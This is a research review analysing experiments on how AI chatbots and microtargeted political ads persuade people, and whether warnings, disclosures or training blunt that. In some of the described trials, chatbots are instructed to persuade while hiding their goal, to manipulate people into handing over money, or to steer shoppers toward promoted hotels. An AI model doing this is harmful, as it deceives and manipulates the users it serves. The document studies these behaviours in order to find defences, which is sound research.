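A defence against covert persuasion would be very hard to test. A simple comparison would need more than 50,000 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a warning that halves an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Measuring attitudes beforehand would reduce that number, but not to a small one. Trials of defences will probably have to use open persuasion or conversations that steer people toward the topic.

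### What a defence has to counter

Lessons about manipulation techniques, like those in *Bad News* and the prebunking videos, are poorly suited to countering this kind of persuasion because the models persuade best with facts and evidence. In *Just the Facts*, they were about two-thirds less persuasive when they had to rely on stories and feelings.

The harder problem is that an AI told to argue for a position will mostly choose evidence that supports it, although none of these experiments measured how one-sided the evidence was. People can't check each claim at the speed of these conversations, since 37 claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds. Rebuttals prepared in advance would cover only a few of them. It seems more promising to teach people that a long list of facts can leave out the other side, and to get them to ask for it.

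Having heard opposing arguments before may not protect people much against AI persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, people who said they had already heard many arguments against their conspiracy theory changed their minds about as much as others did. People who had found those earlier arguments weak changed their minds less, by 3.5 points for each standard deviation in how weak they found them. Inoculation theory would predict this, because a weak argument that someone has already dismissed works like McGuire's small dose. But the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, a Bayesian test was inconclusive, and stubborn people may call every opposing argument weak.

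Teaching people to notice one-sided evidence may also protect them less when a chatbot wants them to act, for example by choosing an amount to donate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action than at changing attitudes. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion tactics the researchers asked about, and the largest difference was in helping them make a concrete plan to give. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

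## Warnings on political ads matched to personality

Political ads matched to personality are a simpler case than chatbot conversations, because the text is fixed and only the fit between ad and reader varies. In a conversation, the small gain from personal data is hard to separate from everything else the chatbot does. Researchers have had good results teaching people to recognize ads aimed at their personality, but putting warnings on such ads barely changed how persuasive people found them.

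### Recognizing an ad aimed at you

Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people’s ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, tried to inoculate people against microtargeting, or fitting messages to people's personal characteristics. They analysed data from 828 young British women across two experiments. The women looked at ten beauty ads from earlier research, half designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and half for introverts. They judged whether each ad was aimed at someone with their own personality.

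In the first experiment, one group of women first answered eight questions about their extraversion and saw how they ranked against other people. They correctly judged whether ads were targeted 90% of the time, compared with 64% for a control group that had answered questions about technology. Guessing would give 50%. The gain also appeared in an ROC analysis, so the women had not simply become more likely to call any ad targeted.

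The second experiment tested parts of this lesson separately. Women who only read a description of extraversion got 72% right, about the same as women who read an unrelated description (70%). Those who also answered the extraversion questions, without learning their score, got 83% right, compared with 67% after the unrelated questions. So thinking about their own personality helped the women, but knowing which trait the advertisers were using did not help by itself.

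Microtargeting would be harder to spot on a social media feed than in the experiment by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues. They told participants that every ad targeted a personality type, and they scored the answers against the same questionnaire that the trained group had just completed. A participant who had just read that she was an extravert only had to recognize an ad for extraverts. On a feed, she would first have to suspect that someone had matched the ad to her, and then work out which trait they had used.

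The experiments also didn't measure persuasion. Someone who recognizes an ad as aimed at her may still like it and buy the product. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues left it to future research to find out whether better detection makes people more resistant.

### How much matching adds

Before testing a warning, researchers had to show that matched ads have an advantage to remove. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied openness to experience, a personality trait that includes seeking out new experiences and examining oneself. They used a language model to predict how strongly each of ten real Facebook political ads would appeal to people high in openness. They then calculated how badly each ad fitted each reader, with both scores in standard deviations:

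mismatch = |reader's openness − ad's openness|

Readers rated each ad's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. For each additional standard deviation of mismatch between the ad and the reader's personality, ratings fell by 0.07 points among 440 people and by 0.08 points in a repeat study of about 800.

Simchon and colleagues also asked two AI models to rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, quotes two versions of a call for worldwide access to vaccines. The version for open readers invited them to "experience the extraordinary", while the version for less open readers recommended "the traditional approach". Ratings of the GPT-3 ads fell by 0.01 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader, which was not significant. Ratings of the ChatGPT ads fell by 0.03 points. These were early models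 working from a short request, so current ones may do better.

Simchon and colleagues estimate that removing a typical mismatch between an ad and its reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded when their rating of the ad passed the middle of the scale, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many would change their political views. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reworked their data and found that ratings varied far more between ads and between people than with how well the ad matched the reader. A campaign would therefore probably gain more by finding a better ad than by matching a mediocre one to its readers.

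### Three trials of a warning

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a pop-up that a browser extension could one day display. The extension would compare an ad's style with the user's personality and alert the user when the match looked suspiciously close.

The researchers chose British political ads from Facebook and recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each person rated 15 ads without images, ten written in a style that suited their personality and five in a style that did not. A pop-up covered five of the matched ads, chosen at random, until the reader closed it. In the later studies, it described the ad as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and named psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

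The first study's pop-up also explained microtargeting and its dangers. For Study 2a, Carrella and colleagues moved this explanation to the instructions, described how the extension worked and checked that people had understood. They also removed ads that gave government advice, for example on COVID-19 measures, because a warning on sound advice could confuse people. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in the team's research.

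The table gives the results in points on the 1–5 scale, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the pop-up's effect divided by the advantage of matched over mismatched ads.

| Study | People | Advantage of matched ads | Reduction from the pop-up | Share of the advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 (0.061 to 0.369) | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 (0.011 to 0.287) | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 22% |
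| 2b | 669 | 0.171 (0.014 to 0.328) | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) | 37% |

Matched ads did better than unmatched ads in all three studies and kept most of their advantage when they carried a warning. The pop-up's effect reached statistical significance only in Study 2b, and only narrowly. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful impact.

### How strong the null result is

The studies look very sensitive. Carrella and colleagues calculated that they had a 99.5%, 94.6% and 99.1% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in the persuasiveness of matched ads. But the 5% refers to the whole rating, which was about 2.7 to 2.8 points, and matching contributed only a small part of that. In Study 1:

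5% of the rating = 0.05 × 2.69 = 0.135 points

share of the matching advantage = 0.135 ÷ 0.215 = 63%

In Studies 2a and 2b, a 5% reduction would have removed 92% and 83% of the advantage from matching, respectively. The high power therefore applies to detecting a pop-up that removes most or nearly all of that advantage. Based on the published standard errors, the chance of detecting a pop-up that halved the advantage was roughly 85%, 53% and 77%.

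The equivalence tests have the same limitation. Carrella and colleagues treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, and the pop-up's effect was within this limit in every study. But 0.126 points is 59% to 85% of the advantage the pop-up was meant to remove, so a pop-up that removed more than half of the advantage could still count as having no practical effect.

Combining the three estimates, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a reduction of 0.043 points (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.082), about a quarter of the combined advantage of 0.176. The calculation is rough because it treats the studies as independent, although the last two probably used the same ads. Still, it suggests that the pop-up reduced the advantage slightly. The pop-up did not eliminate the advantage and probably did not halve it.

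Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings about chatbots halved the total change in people's attitudes. The pop-up's quarter isn't comparable, because it is a share of only the small extra rating that came from matching. The total persuasive effect of the ads is unknown because there was no group that saw no ads.

The comparison with mismatched ads may also exaggerate the effect of matching. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic ones. If mismatched political ads are also less persuasive than generic ones, a generic ad would score between the mismatched and matched ads, and part of the 0.176 difference would come from the mismatched ads' poor fit. A warning on the matched ad couldn't be expected to remove that part.

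### Why the warning may have failed

The advantage was small, so a partial benefit from the warning was hard to detect. But a fully effective warning would have shown up clearly in the combined data, so the advantage's small size doesn't explain why most of it survived.

The choice of openness as the trait probably doesn't explain why disclosure failed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, showed 471 people pairs of AI-written iPhone ads for opposite personalities. People preferred ads that fitted their own openness, conscientiousness or extraversion. Telling some of them that an AI had written the ads for different personalities didn't significantly change these preferences. With only about 157 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the preferences, and phone ads may provoke less resistance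 than political ones.

A more serious concern is that Carrella and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found each ad, including whether they liked it and would click on its link, but not whether their political views had changed. A reader might recognize how an ad is trying to influence them, rate it as appealing, and still not be persuaded. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between the ratings and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is moderate, so the ratings could miss a real change in attitudes.

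Measuring attitudes might not have changed the result, though. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured people's support for the policies discussed in written messages. Although 94.6% of people believed the labels about who had written the messages, an AI label did not significantly reduce persuasion. This is only indirect evidence, because people can't learn from an AI label whether a message was tailored to them. We don't know whether the pop-up protected people's views in a way that didn't show up in their ratings.

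The content of the warning probably matters more. Knowing that an ad's style suits them doesn't help readers work out who paid for it, what the sponsor wants or which facts it leaves out. They have little reason to think worse of the policy, so ignoring the warning may be reasonable. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad was right for them.

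Similar ratings do change when a label tells people something they care about. In *Online political adverts*, Stafford, Gordon and colleagues (2024) showed British voters real Facebook ads under the name of Labour, the Conservatives or an apparently non-partisan group. Across three experiments, voters could respond better to content that clashed with their politics when it carried a non-partisan name than when it carried the opposing party's. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure, which revealed a chatbot's instructions to persuade, also reduced persuasion.

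These results make it plausible that the pop-up failed because it described a style instead of a motive, but they don't prove it. A party label also works through people's loyalty to their own side, which has little to do with noticing manipulation. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of warning on the same ads, which none of these trials did.

Consent may also have mattered. Participants knew the personality data came from surveys they had filled in themselves, and people object more when a company infers their personality from their behaviour or tracks them across websites. A warning about secretly collected data might have annoyed them enough to change their ratings. Carrella and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

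Their design could also have hidden some of the benefit. Everyone saw ads with and without the pop-up, and in the last two studies everyone read about microtargeting first. If that made people wary of all the ads, comparing ads with and without the pop-up would miss the effect. A pilot study with 565 people avoided part of this problem by showing the pop-ups to only one group. It also found no significant effect, but it had only about a 25% chance of detecting the reduction the researchers were looking for.

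### Detecting tailoring and resisting it

The pop-up marked ads whose style matched the viewer's personality, so people didn't have to detect them on their own. The marked ads mostly kept their advantage, which suggests that recognizing a matched ad isn't enough to resist it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' training could therefore teach people to detect matched ads perfectly and still leave them about as easy to persuade.

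Other studies have also found that recognizing persuasion doesn't necessarily help people resist it. *Shielding citizens?* (Dobber, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2023) tested labels on political ads with 1,331 people. Labels based on the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed American law increased people's persuasion knowledge but were unlikely to make the ads less effective. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) had 240 people rank three stocks before and after talking to an AI. When the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, people noticed, yet 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it didn't tailor them.

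Working out for yourself that an ad is targeting you might still protect you more than closing a pop-up warning, because it takes some thought and may feel more like catching someone out. Carrella and colleagues propose combining the warning with Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' self-reflection exercise. A trial of the combination should measure support for the advertised policy as well as whether people detect the targeting. It should also include generic ads, some with warnings, because otherwise a fall in ratings could just mean that people dislike any ad with a warning.

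A working browser extension would also raise false alarms. An ad can suit someone's personality by chance, and a politician who always writes in a traditional style will match many traditional readers without targeting anyone. The model that scored the ads is not very accurate. Lewandowsky and colleagues report correlations of 0.08 to 0.19 between people's personality and what the model predicted from texts they had read. In the trials, the researchers selected both the readers and the ads to make the matches clear. On an ordinary feed, many warnings would be wrong, and people might soon start closing them unread.

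## Warnings and disclosures before a chatbot conversation

The pop-ups describing the style of tailored ads had little effect, but warnings about a chatbot's motives have worked much better. In experiments from 2026, people who read that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them, or who saw its instructions, changed their views roughly half as much as people who read nothing. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI, as EU law now generally requires, made no measurable difference. Warnings can also make people resist a chatbot that is right.

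### A short general warning

In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand tested a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. The warning contained no arguments about the topic and no advice on how to respond. Everyone then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that tried to change their mind.

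In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome, scored from 0 to 100, combined four ratings, such as support for denser housing nearby, with a choice between giving $100 to an organization that works against gentrification and giving it to one that promotes zoning reform. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

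In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points (−0.04 to 6.51), just short of statistical significance. Another group read the same warning and also learned which side the AI would argue for. Their attitude change was 3.50 points smaller than the control group's (0.06 to 6.93).

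Naming the side therefore added only 0.27 points, which was far from statistically significant. Going by the published figures, however, the true difference could be about three points in either direction, nearly as large as the effect of the whole warning. People may also have learned little from the extra sentence, since the position of a chatbot arguing for a higher minimum wage soon becomes clear.

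The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. On a 0–100 scale, trust fell 0.83 points more than in the control group, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 points to a rise of 0.69. Orchinik and Rand conclude that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically. This is plausible, but a general question about trust doesn't measure whether warned people would also resist a chatbot that gave them good information.

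### What the 48% means

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), or 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40). The difference in points is more reliable because the percentage also depends on how much the control group's attitudes changed, and they changed not only because of persuasion.

The chatbot argued against the view of anyone who started below 40 or above 60 on the scale, so some of the movement was probably the usual drift from extreme answers to milder ones. (For people who started between 40 and 60, the direction was random, so drift should matter much less.)

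Drift cancels out of the difference in points, but it makes the percentage too low:

true reduction = reported reduction ÷ (1 − share of the control group's change due to drift)

If drift made up a quarter of the control group's change, the warning would have removed 48.1% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 64% of the actual persuasion. Nobody knows the real share, because neither experiment included a group that had a neutral conversation.

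Another problem may have made the percentage too high. Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic in the second experiment, where each group had only about 27 people per topic. If such a small control group happened to move a long way, the formula gives a larger reduction and a smaller standard error, so that topic gets more weight in the average. This may partly explain why the percentage looks so much more precise than the difference in points. The two errors work in opposite directions, and "about half" is still a sensible summary, mainly because a trial with a better baseline found the same.

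### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran that trial with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.6 and used the most persuasive instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which tell the model to rely on facts and not to reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in those experiments, so the results apply to subjects on which people are open to argument.

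Participants were in one of three groups:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat.
- The disclosure group saw the same card with more information. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and mentioned that it would not admit to persuading them. Their banner said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

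Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 in the label group and 6.3 in the disclosure group. After adjustment for people's starting views and the policy they discussed, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points compared with the control group (4.36 to 9.19).

Drift is less of a problem here because the chatbot argued for its assigned policy whether or not the person already agreed, and the average starting rating was almost exactly 50. People who drifted down from high ratings would therefore have roughly balanced those who drifted up from low ones, so the disclosure probably did remove about half of the persuasion.

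The effect was also fairly consistent across policies. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.16 points on the less persuadable half and by 7.62 on the more persuadable half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also report a protective effect for all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because they had only about 25 people per policy and used a method that pulls each estimate toward the overall average.

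People who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion might report less change to avoid looking gullible. The transcripts suggest that at least some of the resistance was real. During the conversation, before giving a final rating, 15.5% of the disclosure group used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group. Orchinik and Rand's charity question also partly guards against this problem because it involved real money, but they did not report its results separately.

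The disclosure group sent slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 versus 3.0), so they had not simply lost interest. Compared with the label group, they rated the chatbot as more manipulative and about five points colder, but they were not significantly angrier.

### Why the AI label made no difference

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the label's effect was practically zero, because a noisy trial can produce a non-significant result even when there is a real effect. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. They then ran two tests, one to rule out a reduction of 3.7 points or more and one to rule out an increase of that size. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between −3.7 and 3.7 points.

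The label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within the equivalence limits. Even at the edge of that interval, the label would have removed only about 2 of the 12.6 points. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the ad pop-up tests gave, because their equivalence limits covered most of the advantage the pop-ups could have removed.

In the label group, 97.8% of people remembered the label. They learned little from it, since even without a label, 98% of the control group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of that group wrongly remembered seeing a label. A polished, well-informed answer that appears within seconds is probably enough to show people that they are talking to an AI.

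The label matters because it follows the approach of EU law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. Its first paragraph requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that users know they are interacting with an AI, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular design. Users must be told this clearly and no later than the first interaction, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The duty does not apply where the use of AI is obvious, or to certain systems legally authorized for fighting crime.

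Other parts of Article 50 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, notices about systems that recognize emotions or sort people by biometric data, and labels on deepfakes and some AI-written texts about matters of public interest. None of them requires a campaign to tell people what its chatbot is trying to persuade them of.

The European Commission lists reducing "manipulation at scale" among the purposes of these rules. An AI label can do little to reduce manipulation when users already know they are talking to an AI. It could be more useful when they can't tell, such as when a campaign texts voters, although the trial did not test this. Even then, the label might not help, because in Tomaino's experiments on everyday matters of opinion, people argued back less when they believed their partner was an AI.

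Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a better model. It requires political ads to carry a label and name their sponsor, and advertisers who use personal data to target people must explain how they did so. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots, but an equivalent rule for them could require a campaign to disclose its sponsor, the position it wants people to adopt and the chatbot's instructions.

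It isn't clear how much detail a disclosure needs. The one in the trial included the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so the results can't show which part worked. Orchinik and Rand's general warning had none of these details and reduced attitude change by a similar share. One clear sentence about the chatbot's purpose might therefore be enough, and more people would read it than a page of instructions.

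### Why a shopping warning failed

In the shopping experiment from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a briefing about promoted products and a "Sponsored" label disclosed the chatbot's commercial motive but did not protect people.

Shoppers may already expect websites to promote products, in which case the warning, like the AI label, gave them no new reason for doubt. Or they may not have connected the warning with the chatbot's friendly advice. The participants' reactions favour the second explanation, because they found the debriefing, which described the study as research on manipulation by AI, much more informative than the labels they saw while shopping. The word "sponsored" may be too familiar to make people reconsider a chatbot's recommendation.

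Timing may also matter. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted to people's physiological signals, and the researchers disclosed this halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not clearly change. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings. The experiment is still a reason not to judge a disclosure only by how people rate the chatbot.

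### Warnings that weaken accurate corrections

In all of these trials, less persuasion counts as a good result, but sometimes the chatbot is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. These included the views that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 was instructed to talk participants out of such a view in three rounds without making anything up.

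Before the conversation, people saw one of three messages or none. The first was an even-handed notice that AI systems can have biases and that companies try to reduce them. The second was a short partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, for Republicans, or right, for Democrats. The third was a longer version of that warning, with true but selected facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

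Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without a message and by 0.86 points with the longer partisan warning. The longer warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%), and the short version reduced it by 23% (9% to 35%). The share of people who completely abandoned their misconception was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the longer warning, so about 12 in every 100 people kept a view they would otherwise have given up.

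| Notice | Change without it | Reduction | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | 8.42 of 100 points | 2.06 | 48% |
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 of 100 points | None | None |
| Purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 of 100 points | 6.3 | 50% |
| Even-handed notice about bias (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 of 4 points | 0.03 (not significant) | None detected |
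| Short partisan warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 of 4 points | 0.27 | 23% |
| Longer partisan warning (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 1.20 of 4 points | 0.34 | 28% |

The share in the first row can't be calculated from the other two numbers because Orchinik and Rand averaged the percentages and the points separately. DiGiuseppe and Robison's percentages are probably somewhat too low because their study selected people who agreed with a misconception, and some of those people would have given a milder answer the second time anyway.

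The result for the even-handed notice is the most surprising in the table, because the notice resembles Orchinik and Rand's general warning but could have removed at most about a sixth of the effect. Its wording was more reassuring. It described systems "designed to provide balanced responses" and biases that companies work to reduce, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned deliberate persuasion and one-sided evidence. People seem to become more careful when they suspect that someone is using an AI to influence them, but not when they are told only that it may be imperfect. The difference could also come from the topics, since Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may affect factual beliefs and political attitudes differently.

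The partisan warnings worked by making people argue back. Those who saw the longer warning wrote more, challenged the chatbot more often, and showed little sign of disengaging. Inoculation researchers usually hope for this reaction, but here it helped people defend a mistaken belief. Arguing back is good only when the chatbot is wrong, and people can't learn whether it is from a warning about motives.

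These warnings were also selective. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same chatbot's bias, and the researchers told them afterwards that research on such bias is inconclusive. Anyone who dislikes what chatbots say about tax cuts or immigration can spread a similar message, and it will work on some people even if it refutes none of the chatbot's claims.

The accuracy of DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot is somewhat uncertain, because they relied on GPT-4.1 to determine the economic consensus on each topic and don't report a fact-check of the conversations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked their chatbot's claims with the same automated method as Hackenburg and colleagues. It rated 95.7% of 12,681 claims as accurate, so the disclosure mostly weakened persuasion by true statements. That isn't necessarily bad, since a chatbot can mislead people by presenting only the truths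 that favor one side.

Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose 100 people each have a conversation that shifts their beliefs by 10 points, and 90 of the conversations correct a mistake while 10 create one. A warning that halved every effect would prevent 50 points of harmful change and 450 points of useful change. If only the 10 misleading chatbots carried the warning, all the useful change would remain.

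This is a reason to disclose the purpose of particular chatbots instead of warning people about all of them. A purpose disclosure would still weaken some good persuasion, for example if a health service openly instructed a chatbot to encourage vaccination. None of these trials measured that effect directly by giving the same warning before conversations with an accurate chatbot and a misleading one.

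### What sixty years of forewarning research adds

Most of the recent results fit what Wood and Quinn found in 2003 about warnings against persuasion. Across 17 studies, people warned before a message were persuaded 0.38 standard deviations less than people who weren't warned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure had an effect of 0.25. In both cases, the warning reduced the message's effect but didn't eliminate it. In seven of the older studies, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who never received the message, though that figure varied a lot between studies.

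The older studies also support Orchinik and Rand's finding that a general warning works about as well as a specific one. Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations. Those that gave only the topic and position reduced it by 0.42, and those that gave the intent, topic and position reduced it by 0.39. Each figure comes from three to seven studies, so small differences could have gone undetected.

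Warnings worked much better when people cared about the topic. In six experiments, they reduced persuasion by 0.92 on topics that would soon affect participants, such as a new exam at their own university, but by only 0.01 on topics that would not. Yet Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure worked even though participants rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100. Perhaps the quoted instructions gave participants a reason to be careful that they would not have found for themselves, whereas the older warnings typically just announced a speech or an article.

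A warning also works better when people aren't distracted between the warning and the message. In three studies that gave people an unrelated task during that time, the warning made no significant difference. Wood and Quinn conclude that people resist by thinking about the issue, which distraction prevents. The chatbot trials avoided this problem by showing the warning just before the conversation, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial people had to keep the warning card open for at least ten seconds. A notice that users accept once, when they create an account, would probably do much less.

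The same explanation suggests that warnings may work better if people write down their thoughts about the issue before they see the message. In three studies where people did this after the warning, their resistance was 0.64, compared with 0.38 in the main analysis. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and two of the three studies used a different kind of control group. A chatbot trial could easily test this by asking people to type their own reasons before the chatbot sends its first message.

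### What could weaken a warning in everyday use

Each trial covered one conversation and measured attitudes immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether warned people still differ from unwarned people a month later. Warned people might forget the warning sooner than the chatbot's arguments, and their views could then gradually move toward its position.

People also stop noticing messages that they see every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect repeated exposure to weaken their disclosure. Even in the trial, only 79.1% of the disclosure group remembered it correctly. Assuming that it worked only on people who remembered it, the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion among them by 8.57 points. If just 30% of users took in such a notice on a busy screen, the average reduction would be:

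0.30 × 8.57 = 2.6 points

That is less than half of what the trial found. If a notice appeared only on chatbots instructed to persuade, people would see it less often and might keep reading it for longer.

A disclosure could also protect people by making them refuse the conversation. The trials can't measure this because everyone had to chat. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described a planned campaign conversation to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. The campaign disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade, and whether it used a person or a chatbot. Mentioning a chatbot had no significant effect on people's interest in taking part. Stating a persuasive aim lowered it slightly in Britain, by 0.23 points on a 7-point scale, and not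 significantly in the United States. So most of the protection would have to come from how people behave once the conversation has started.

But people in both countries thought worse of the organization behind the campaign, by about 0.4 points when it wanted to persuade them and about 0.5 when it used a chatbot. Participants in the disclosure trial also wanted stronger penalties for such campaigns. An honest campaign would thus lose persuasive power and goodwill by disclosing its instructions, while a dishonest one could say nothing or describe its chatbot as a neutral guide. If users came to expect disclosures, a chatbot without one might seem more trustworthy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them.

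A covert influence operation would ignore such a rule, but a school, an election authority or a browser could show Orchinik and Rand's general warning without the chatbot operator's help. The warning would reach people who talk to dishonest chatbots, but it would also make people more wary of honest ones.

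## Training people before they meet a persuasive chatbot

Training takes longer than a warning, but it can let people practise answering a chatbot, and it might do better than a warning at helping them resist bad requests without also refusing good ones. Two small experiments from 2026 tested training. In one, a 15-minute tutorial on how language models work made people somewhat less likely to do what a persuasive chatbot wanted, but it didn't clearly help them tell good requests from bad ones. In the other, arguing with a chatbot seemed to protect people against a misleading essay, though that result depends heavily on how the researchers analysed the data.

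### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial called LLMimic on 274 American adults. The player takes the role of a language model and goes through three stages of its training:

- In pretraining, the player predicts the next word of a text. Wrong choices raise the "loss", a score for the model's errors.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the player imitates example answers, including bad ones. One example suggests that New York was once considered the American capital, so the "correct" answer to a question about the capital is New York.
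- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the player picks whichever of two answers a reward model ranks higher. Personalized, persuasive answers win and harmful ones lose.

Four of the nine tasks are about manipulation or persuasion. In one of them, the player produces a persuasive message about losing weight.

This is a little like *Bad News*, where players also learn about manipulation by doing it. Komissarov argues that AI literacy works as inoculation only if people experience AI's failures directly, and LLMimic offers some of that experience. But its players never practise answering a persuader, so the tutorial lacks refutational preemption and is closer to a lesson in persuasion knowledge.

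The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to one of three chatbots, chosen at random. Each chatbot received the person's demographic details and adapted its messages to them. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second had instructions to manipulate people into handing over money and offered no cause. The third helped people book a hotel in New York and steered them toward "Featured" hotels. The money was imaginary in all three, but the researchers asked people to treat the decision as real.

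| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% (41 of 54) | 69.2% (36 of 52) | 6.7 points |
| Money without a cause | 32.4% (11 of 34) | 26.2% (11 of 42) | 6.2 points |
| Hotel choice | 60.0% (27 of 45) | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 15.3 points |
| All three | 59.4% (79 of 133) | 48.2% (68 of 141) | 11.2 points |

After adjusting for factors such as education and experience with AI, Fan and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.58 (p = .045). When they also adjust for the scenario, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing. A simple comparison of the two overall percentages gives a p-value of about .06, and the effect is not significant in any single scenario.

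The 11.2-point difference is also slightly too high. A larger share of the trained group faced the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, which persuaded few people in either group. If both groups had faced the same mix of scenarios, the difference would have been about 9 points.

Exclusions may also have affected the comparison. The researchers removed 37 people who failed an attention check after the conversation. In the scenario without a cause, people had to remember how much money they had and halve it, while in the others they only had to recognize a charity's name or a part of New York. The harder check probably explains why so few people remain in that scenario. If the check removed different kinds of people from the trained and untrained groups, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

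### Why 42% lower odds doesn't mean 42% fewer people

Fan and colleagues describe the result as 42% lower odds of being persuaded. The odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. Suppose a chatbot persuades 60 of 100 untrained people:

odds without training = 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5

odds with training = 0.58 × 1.5 = 0.87

share persuaded with training = 0.87 ÷ (1 + 0.87) = 47%

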